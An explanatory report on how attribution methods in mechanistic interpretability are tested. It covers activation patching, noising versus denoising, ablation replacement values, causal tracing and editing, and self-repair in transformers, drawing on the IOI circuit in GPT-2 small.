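# How attribution methods in mechanistic interpretability are tested and improved

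## What it means to attribute a behaviour to part of a model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that studies how the internal workings of a neural network produce its behaviour. Engineers choose the training method, but they don't decide what the network learns. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow.

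Given a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, attribution methods score each part of the network by how much the behaviour depends on it. Researchers mostly use these scores early in an investigation, to cut thousands of candidate parts down to a few dozen that they can study closely. If an important part wrongly gets a low score, they will probably never examine it.

### The transformer as a graph

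Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token, with higher logits giving higher probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps between a transformer's input and output in a way that suits attribution well. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits.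 Because layers only add to the stream, at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. A head moves information between token positions. It computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the stream at each position. The dot product of one position's query and another position's key gives a matching score. Softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the head adds a weighted mixture of the values to the stream. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, while values determine what information it moves. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It computes many neurons, each a single number that has gone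 through a nonlinear function, and adds a weighted sum of them to the stream.

A component is any part of a model to which we can attribute a behaviour, such as a head, a neuron or the output of a whole layer. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output into another. Since the residual stream carries every output forward, each component has an edge to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each that is used in much of this research. Finer divisions give far larger numbers. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats each neuron at each token position as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion components for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

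### The indirect object task and the logit difference

The field's standard test case, indirect object identification (IOI), comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". It is enough to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. GPT-2 small performs the task reliably. Over 100,000 generated examples, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to making the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

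That gap is called the logit difference. It is the most common choice of metric, the single number used to represent the behaviour. One reason to use it instead of the probability of "Mary" is that a component that favours names in general would also raise that probability, while subtracting the logit of "John" cancels the component's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) add a second reason in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Components add to the residual stream, and the logit difference is nearly linear in the stream, so a given addition changes it by about the same amount regardless of what other components add. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

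Attribution also needs a contrast between two prompts. The sentence above is the clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour. A corrupted prompt changes that sentence so that the right answer is different. For example, the answer to "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" is "John". Both prompts have the same grammar, setting and two names, so any difference inside the model between the two runs must relate to which name occurs twice.

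### Activation patching

A component's activation is the value it takes on a particular prompt. Activation patching replaces one activation and measures what follows. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt but overwrites component n with its stored value, lets the model compute everything after n as usual, and reads off the metric. Kramár and colleagues write the result as

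I(n) = L(model on the clean prompt with n set to its corrupted value) − L(model on the clean prompt)

where L is the metric. They average I(n) over many prompt pairs when they have them, and rank components by its absolute size. With the logit difference as L, a large negative I(n) means that the right answer depended on n. A positive value means that n was pushing against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues did find heads of that sort in GPT-2 small.

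An invented model with three heads illustrates this. Head A outputs 1 if the giver in the sentence is John and 0 if it is Mary. Head B reads A's output and adds 3 to the logit difference (Mary minus John) if that output is 1, or subtracts 3 if it is 0. Head C always adds 0.5, which favours "Mary". The logit difference is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3 + 0.5 = −2.5 on the corrupted one.

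- Patching B gives −2.5, so I(B) = −2.5 − 3.5 = −6.
- Patching A makes B receive 0 and subtract 3, so I(A) is also −6, even though A itself adds nothing to the logits.
- Patching C changes nothing, because its output is the same on both prompts, so I(C) = 0.

An effect therefore includes everything that happens downstream of the component. Effects also need not add up to the difference between the prompts. A and B together score −12, while the two prompts are only 6 apart. C scores zero even though it raises the logit of "Mary" on every prompt, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these can find the components that deal with the person, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country.

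In this report, the exact effect means the change that activation patching measures. This change is calculated exactly for the chosen prompts, replacement and metric, but it may not be the right measure of importance.

### Noising and denoising

The formula describes noising, which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the behaviour needs the component. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. For the three-head model, both methods pick out A and B. But they can also disagree completely, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. Suppose two heads each send a signal on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one. Suppose also that a later component produces the right answer either only if both signals arrive (AND) or if at least one does (OR).

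| How the two signals combine | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|
| AND | the behaviour breaks | nothing changes |
| OR | nothing changes | the behaviour returns |

Patching one head at a time misses both heads of an AND gate when denoising, and both heads of an OR gate when noising. Trained transformers contain approximations of each. A head that depends on an earlier head acts like part of an AND gate, and redundant heads act like an OR gate. When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead.

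Denoising a late component alone may restore the behaviour, because its clean activation already contains the results of the earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as important, while denoising identifies only the neuron.

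### Ablation, circuits and gradients

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with something uninformative, such as zero, an average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt, which is called noising. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary because later components may depend on the average value of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero and used averages instead.

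Ablation can test many components together. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. To run a circuit on its own, the experimenter ablates everything outside it. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before, others use this to steer later heads away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. When run alone, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference.

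Computing exact effects takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own run of the model for each prompt pair. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate all the effects together. A gradient measures how fast the metric changes when an activation changes by a tiny amount, and one backward pass through the model, the same computation used in training, gives the gradients for every activation. But patching usually changes an activation by a lot, so the estimates can be very inaccurate.

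### Three things that "validated" can mean

Researchers who propose an attribution method or a circuit usually report a test that it passed, but they often leave vague what the test supports. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) reviewed ten interpretability papers and judged that five offered a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions connecting the two, and that three more did so in part. They chose the papers deliberately, so the count doesn't estimate how common the problem is in the field, but it is a good reason to distinguish three kinds of test.

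One kind of test checks an estimate against the exact effect. Kramár and colleagues ranked components by a gradient estimate, ranked them again by activation patching, and looked for components that the estimate had ranked too low. This test requires no human judgement about the mechanism. A perfect result means that the gradient estimate can replace activation patching, which is slower, but it doesn't show whether activation patching finds what matters.

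Another kind of check measures faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The 87% figure for the IOI circuit is a measure of faithfulness. Faithfulness applies to a set of components working together, whereas an exact effect is measured for one component in an otherwise intact model.

The remaining kind of test checks whether a method recovers a mechanism known in advance. Nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary trained model, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. Some researchers use circuits that people worked out by hand, which may themselves be wrong. Others build networks to contain a known mechanism. Tracr, for example, compiles a small program directly into transformer weights, but most of those weights are zero and the result looks little like a trained model.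 Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. During training, they swapped activations between inputs in both the network and the reference program, and penalised the network whenever the two responded differently. They also penalised it whenever a component outside the intended circuit affected the output.

Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. In the OR gate under noising, both heads have an exact effect of zero, so an estimate of zero for each is perfectly accurate, but a circuit that leaves both out fails completely. Something similar may happen in real models. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built IOI circuits from the exact effects of edges and scored their distance from the full model across many circuit sizes, with 0 as the best score. These circuits scored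 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in the newer Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where random circuits scored 0.72 and circuits built from a plain gradient estimate of the same effects scored 0.15. Part of the reason could be that Mueller and colleagues computed the exact effects on fewer examples to save time. They also suspect that the effects of ablating edges one by one may be a poor guide to the effect of ablating thousands together.

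A faithful circuit does not imply accurate estimates either. Hanna and colleagues compared two gradient methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. One method's circuits were at least as faithful as the other's throughout, but its estimates were not consistently closer to the exact effects. It did better on the few dozen most important edges, which determine whether a circuit works. On a subject-verb agreement task, the other method gave too low a score to one essential edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, and its circuits were useless until they contained 1,000 edges.

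Faithfulness also does not determine the mechanism. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical circuits in parallel, joined by an OR, where either circuit alone is faithful but gives only half of the explanation. They found a similar problem in practice. A simplified IOI circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than their 26-head circuit, but it no longer matched the model well once they removed the same heads from both. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to list every candidate circuit. They found that several different circuits could replicate the same behaviour, though results from such small networks do not settle how common this is in language models.

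For their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues trained a transformer to contain a known IOI circuit. They measured how often a method ranks an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it, where guessing scores about 0.5. Edge-level gradient estimates scored between 0.71 and 0.81, but the exact effects they are meant to approximate scored 0.28. The estimates therefore cannot have succeeded because they were close to the exact effects, at least in this one artificial model. The same caveat about fewer examples applies.

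Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from the weaker gradient method were not always faithful, even though they shared most of their components with circuits that people had found by hand. Recovering most of a known circuit therefore does not guarantee faithfulness. Purpose-built models have a different drawback, because training that penalises any influence from outside the intended circuit probably also removes backup heads like those in GPT-2 small, which are one of the main difficulties in analysing an ordinary model.

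## Activation patching and the choices its results depend on, 2020–2024

Researchers check faster attribution methods against activation patching, so arbitrary choices in patching affect those checks too. They developed the technique between 2020 and 2022 in work on gender bias, logical inference, factual recall and indirect object identification (IOI). Each group chose its own corrupted prompts, metric and replacement values. Later comparisons found that these choices can change which components look important.

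### From mediation analysis to path patching

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adapted a statistical method that separates a cause's direct effect from its indirect effect through a mediator. For example, a drug can act on a disease directly, but it can also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which then affects the disease. The aspirin is the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated attention heads and neurons as mediators between a prompt and a gender-biased completion.

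In their worked example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to its value for "man", and recorded the change in the ratio. For the direct effect, they changed the prompt and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. They tested attention heads on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear.

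Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used swaps of this kind to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by first computing the sum of the first two at some location. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6), copies the activation at that location into a run on (1, 2, 3), and checks whether the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. They applied it to two networks trained to judge the logical relation between sentences. One was based on the transformer BERT and had 88% accuracy, and the other was an older recurrent network with 46%. For almost every step of the hypothesised algorithm, they found a location in BERT where swaps had the predicted results on a substantial subset of 1,000 examples. The subsets were much smaller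 for the recurrent network.

They also trained probes, which are classifiers that detect a piece of information in activations. The probes detected the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but swapping activations changed the answer as predicted at only a few. A network can therefore contain information at a location without using it there, which is a strong reason to prefer interventions as the reference measurement.

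Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find where a model stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

1. Run the prompt normally and store the activations.
2. Run it again with random Gaussian noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer reliably answers "Seattle".
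3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the stored activation at one layer and token position, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. For MLP layers, Meng and colleagues restored several adjacent layers at once. They found the largest effects in the early-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and proposed that the model retrieves the fact there.

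None of these procedures shows which component passes information to which. Suppose patching head A changes the output, and head B reads from A. A might act only through B, or it might act directly while B amplifies or weakens its signal. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching tells them apart by changing what a single later component receives from A, while everything else receives A's original output. This is easy for a direct connection because the residual stream is a sum. The experimenter subtracts A's clean output and adds its corrupted output only in the copy of the stream that the chosen component reads.

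Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the logits. Their corrupted prompts replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so no name occurred twice. They first found the name mover heads, which copy the name they attend to, and negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely. By tracing the inputs to the name movers' queries, they then found the S-inhibition heads, which make the name movers attend less to the repeated name ("S" stands for the subject, the person giving the apple). The S-inhibition heads rely on duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, which detect the repetition and pass on its position. The seventh class is the backup name movers. Wang and colleagues judged the circuit on faithfulness, on completeness (whether it still matches the model after the same heads are removed from both) and on minimality (whether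 every head in it is needed), and reported that gaps remained.

### How the corruption and the metric change the answer

Gaussian noise requires no second prompt. The alternative, token replacement, swaps the key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, arithmetic in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, Python documentation completion in a four-layer model, and both IOI and "greater-than" in GPT-2 small. In "greater-than", the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than the first. They used denoising throughout.

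For factual recall, they selected 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' datasets and restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found. With token replacement, the peak almost disappeared, whichever metric they used. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did.

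On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the metric, the two corruptions picked out different heads:

| Class of head in the IOI circuit | Detected with token replacement | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Negative name mover | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
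| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Duplicate token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Both missed most of the name movers, the heads that write the answer, because Zhang and Nanda had corrupted only the second occurrence of the repeated name. When they corrupted the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every combination of corruption and metric found all three name movers. No combination found the S-inhibition heads, so using either design alone would have missed part of the circuit.

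On the greater-than task, noise and token replacement identified mostly different heads, and only those from token replacement agreed well with earlier studies. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Token replacement preserves this pattern but exchanges the names' roles, while noise causes the heads to split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference under token replacement but only about half under noise.

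Measuring patching effects by probability can miss components that work against the right answer. Probability cannot fall below zero, so restoring such a component can lower it only slightly when the corrupted prompt already makes the right answer unlikely. After token replacement, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring one of the negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, too little to count as a detection. Measuring by logit difference detected both negative name movers.

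The choice of metric also affects how strongly results support the claim that models recall facts at the last token of the subject. When Zhang and Nanda replaced tokens, the total MLP effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the effect measured by logit difference was larger at the middle tokens.

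The logit difference can mislead too. Researchers often rescale it so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. If the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, the runs have roughly opposite logit differences. An intervention that removes all information about the names leaves a difference of zero, which is rescaled to about 0.5, or 50% recovery.

Zhang and Nanda also questioned restoring several layers at once. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, and restoring single layers produced only a weak peak. The layers may do something together that none does alone, so the result applies to the window as a whole and can't be attributed to its central layer.

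They recommend using token replacement wherever suitable pairs exist, measuring the logit difference rather than probability, patching single layers before windows of layers, and trying several choices of which token to corrupt. Researchers have followed this advice only in part. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) adopts the logit difference on their recommendation. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses noise at three standard deviations, and concludes that factual recall is more spread out in models that generate text by filling in masked words. The type of corruption alone could flatten the peak in GPT-2 XL, so that comparison would be worth repeating with token replacement.

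### What to put in a component's place

Ablation raises the same issue, because there is no neutral way to remove a component. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can do damage. It can remove information the model needed, which the paper calls deletion, or it can supply wrong information, called spoofing, so that the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one or reaches a state it never encountered in training. A measure of a component's importance should capture only the effect of deletion.

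The invented three-head model from the previous section illustrates this. Head A outputs 1 if the giver is John and 0 if it is Mary, and head B uses this output to add 3 to the logit difference or subtract 3 from it. Setting A to zero gives B the value for Mary instead of removing the information, so the model confidently gives the wrong answer whenever the giver is John. A value from a random prompt indicates the wrong giver about half the time. A never produces the average, 0.5, so the result depends on how B handles that value. If B responds in proportion, it adds nothing to the logit difference, which is what we would want. But if B treats everything above 0.3 as "John", it responds to the average as if the giver were always John, which is spoofing too.

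Li and Janson let the data choose the value. For a component A of a model M, they define the optimal constant as

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M with A set to a, M) over the task's prompts

where L is a loss that measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the full model's. They start from A's average value and improve it by gradient descent, the same procedure used to train networks, while leaving the model's weights unchanged. Since a\* is the same for every prompt, it can't reveal anything about a particular prompt. It also does the least damage of any replacement with this property. If a method draws its replacement values at random, its expected loss is an average over the constants it might draw, and this average can't be lower than the loss for the best constant.

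Li and Janson compared the methods on attention heads and MLP layers in the IOI task. The table gives the correlation between each method's ranking of components and the ranking from matched corrupted prompts, which they consider the best existing measure where such prompts are available. The last column gives the loss from the optimal constant divided by the loss from each method, for the median component.

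| Replacement | What it assumes | Rank correlation with matched prompts | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Later components treat zero as no signal | 0.59 | 11% |
| Average | Later components treat the average as neutral | 0.83 | 33% |
| Value on a random prompt | Wrong information does little extra harm | 0.83 | 18% |
| Value on a matched corrupted prompt | The two prompts differ only in what matters for the task | 1 | 89% |
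| Optimal constant | The chosen prompts and loss represent the behaviour | 0.91 | 100% |

For the median component, about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing. The optimal constant gave the results closest to those from matched prompts, and it doesn't require anyone to design such prompts, so it is useful for behaviours with no obvious counterpart prompt. Li and Janson also report that it led to smaller circuits with lower loss and located factual recall better than earlier methods.

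Optimal ablation needs a separate optimisation for each component, and the best constant depends on what else has been ablated, so recomputing it for every candidate circuit in a search is impractical. Some constants will still spoof. In the version of the example where B has a threshold at 0.3, every value of A makes B respond as if the giver were John or as if the giver were Mary. Like activation patching, optimal ablation also misses head C, whose output is the same on every prompt.

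### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues supported their tracing result by editing facts in the model. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix in an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys, such as a representation of "Space Needle", to values, such as its location. ROME makes a small change to the matrix so that the key returns a new value. Edits to middle layers also changed the model's answers to other phrasings of the fact, and mostly didn't affect its answers about other subjects. They took this as confirmation that these layers can store facts.

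If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layer with the largest tracing effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that the best layer to edit was largely unrelated to the layer that tracing identified, according to the summary in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026).

This can happen because an edit can override a mechanism from elsewhere in the model. In the three-head model, changing head C to add 10 instead of 0.5 would make the model answer "Mary" every time, even though C does not help identify the giver. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact at that layer, and tracing may have found the right place even if it doesn't predict where editing works. Hase and colleagues traced facts with Gaussian noise, so their result doesn't settle whether traces made with token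 replacement would predict editing any better.

*KnowledgeDebugger* reports that causal tracing pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20 for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, depending on which of three phrasings was used. These are only a few examples, but a method meant to find where a fact is stored should not depend this much on the wording.

One response is to rely less on tracing. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that activation patching finds where a signal takes effect while the model runs, which may be a place that only routes or combines information. It proposes intervening on weights to find the signal's source. Researchers who want to edit a model can also skip tracing and try the edit at each layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites Hase and colleagues as a reason for doing this, and tests ROME across the layers of Mamba, a non-transformer language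 model. On this view, localisation is useful for explaining a computation, but researchers who want to change the computation have to test the change separately.

### Later results on prompts, direction and combinations

Zhang and Nanda left open how noising compares with denoising. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two measure different quantities. Let Y be the metric, and define both effects so that a positive number means the component helps:

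- noising effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with the component corrupted)
- denoising effect = Y(corrupted run with the component clean) − Y(corrupted run)

They call the difference between the two, noising minus denoising, the interaction. It measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is positive for a head in an AND gate and negative for one in an OR gate.

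The size of the interaction depends heavily on the prompts. When the two names were swapped, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically on the IOI task (rank correlation 0.92). With the three unrelated names that Wang and colleagues used, the correlation was only 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activations. This explains why Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects nearly add up to the total effect, since their test of attention heads changed only one pronoun.

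Similar prompts can hide parts of a circuit. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, although one ranked second with unrelated names. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so a head that detects repetition has less difference to detect. Unrelated names also have a drawback, because the name mover with the largest denoising effect, 2.58, had a noising effect of only 0.29 and fell from first place to twelfth. These results strengthen Zhang and Nanda's advice to try several corruptions, and they are also a reason to report both noising and denoising.

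Circuit studies also tend to assume that an effect measured in an otherwise normal run would stay the same if another component changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time generally can't test this assumption. They propose two extra runs for each pair of heads. One replaces both heads, and the other replaces the earlier head but holds the later head at its clean output. The difference between their results is the later head's effect after the earlier one has changed.

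They tried this on S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small. The name mover's effect typically shifted by 2.6% of its usual size, although the largest shift in a typical run was 17%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small shifts, but the planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because many of those shifts were too close to numerical noise. The result is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because those involve everything else in the model rather than just one other head. The experiment also doesn't measure how S-inhibition changes what the name mover writes, because it fixes the name mover's output.

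A more basic worry is that putting a natural activation into a different run can create a combination that the model never produces by itself. This worry applies even to token replacement, the case for which is that natural prompts produce natural activations. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their usual distribution. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested when this matters by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt but could switch on during an intervention, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions had produced the expected answer by the wrong route.

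On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of how far a patched activation was from natural activations did worse than guessing at identifying misleading successes. Liu and Chen had better results when they restricted later neurons to their usual ranges and measured how much of the answer disappeared. This worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. This suggests that the kind of error the test can detect is rare in these models, but misleading successes that keep every neuron within its normal range could still be common.

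## Compensation by other components and misleading patches, 2022–2025

Activation patching can measure an effect exactly and still mislead researchers about what a component does. When an experimenter removes a component, the rest of the model may compensate, which researchers call self-repair, so an important component looks unimportant. Patching only part of a component can instead make an unimportant component look important, because the patch may change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

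### Removing one cause and removing both

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill. The prisoner survives only if both soldiers are stopped, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither caused the death.

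Removing one soldier shows whether the prisoner would have lived if that soldier alone had not fired, and removing both shows whether the death depended on the pair. Neither test shows what each soldier actually did. If the second soldier has orders to fire only when the first does not, the second does not fire when both are present, but all the removals give the same results as before.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) borrows two terms from philosophy for these cases. Overdetermination is when two causes are active together and each is enough alone, and preemption is when one cause is active and another is in reserve. Mueller classes the backup name movers of the IOI circuit as preemption. Wang and colleagues found these heads after they removed the three name movers and the model could still do the task. They repeated path patching on the altered model and picked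 the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the logits. Some of these heads were already active in the intact model, where four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name.

Mueller argues that ordinary ablation finds the active cause and misses the backup, but it finds the active cause only if the backup is imperfect, since a perfect backup would leave the output unchanged. Researchers can find the backup by removing the components they have already found and testing again, as Wang and colleagues did. Overdetermination is harder to find because removing any one of the causes leaves the output unchanged. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 runs for each pair of prompts, and testing larger groups quickly becomes impractical. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination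 in a large language model. Components with the same effect usually add to each other, so removing any one of them measurably changes the output. Edin and colleagues have since described a similar redundancy inside the attention softmax.

### What a component writes and what its removal costs

To detect self-repair, researchers need a measure of a component's contribution that doesn't depend on how the rest of the model reacts. The usual choice is direct logit attribution, which reads the contribution straight from the component's output. For the IOI task,

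direct effect of n = (u(Mary) − u(John)) · (output of n) / S

where u(Mary) and u(John) are the vectors that the unembedding uses to compute the two logits. S is a normalisation factor proportional to the size of the final residual stream. Most transformers divide the stream by such a factor before the unembedding, a step called layer normalisation. Because the stream is a sum, one run of the model gives the direct effects of all components, and together they account for the logit difference, apart from a constant.

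In the three-head model from the first section, head B has a direct effect of 3 on the clean prompt and head C has a direct effect of 0.5. Head A acts only through B, so its direct effect is 0, even though patching it changes the logit difference by 6. Direct logit attribution therefore can't replace patching, but comparing the two shows how later components respond.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. For each prompt, they took the attention and MLP layers one at a time and replaced the layer's output at the last token with its value on other prompts. They expected this to weaken the model's answer by at least the layer's direct effect, since it should also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it weakened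 the answer by less.

Removing attention layer 18 on one prompt caused attention layer 20 to increase its contribution. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Later MLP layers, which lowered the favoured answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less once the attention layer no longer promoted that answer. Compensation was strongest when middle layers were removed, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The replacement attention layer contributed more of the compensation after early removals, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the MLP layers.

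Whole layers are large things to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead and tested them on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

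If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, measured on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The repair was usually partial, but for the same head it could be almost zero on one token and more than 100% on another, where removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

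### Three ways to restore a lost effect

A replacement head is only one possible mechanism. Rushing and Nanda found that layer normalisation also restores part of the loss. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation factor falls from S to a smaller value S′, and dividing by a smaller number magnifies everything that remains. If no other component reacts, and the replacement output has no direct effect of its own, then

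change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect of the head

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's effect. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the scaling factor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens when Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with activations from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Across many layers and models, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this figure rough because they had to cap extreme values to compute it.

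Rushing and Nanda also traced the MLP response to individual neurons. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7. They call the neuron's subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of the MLP response. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons responded on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

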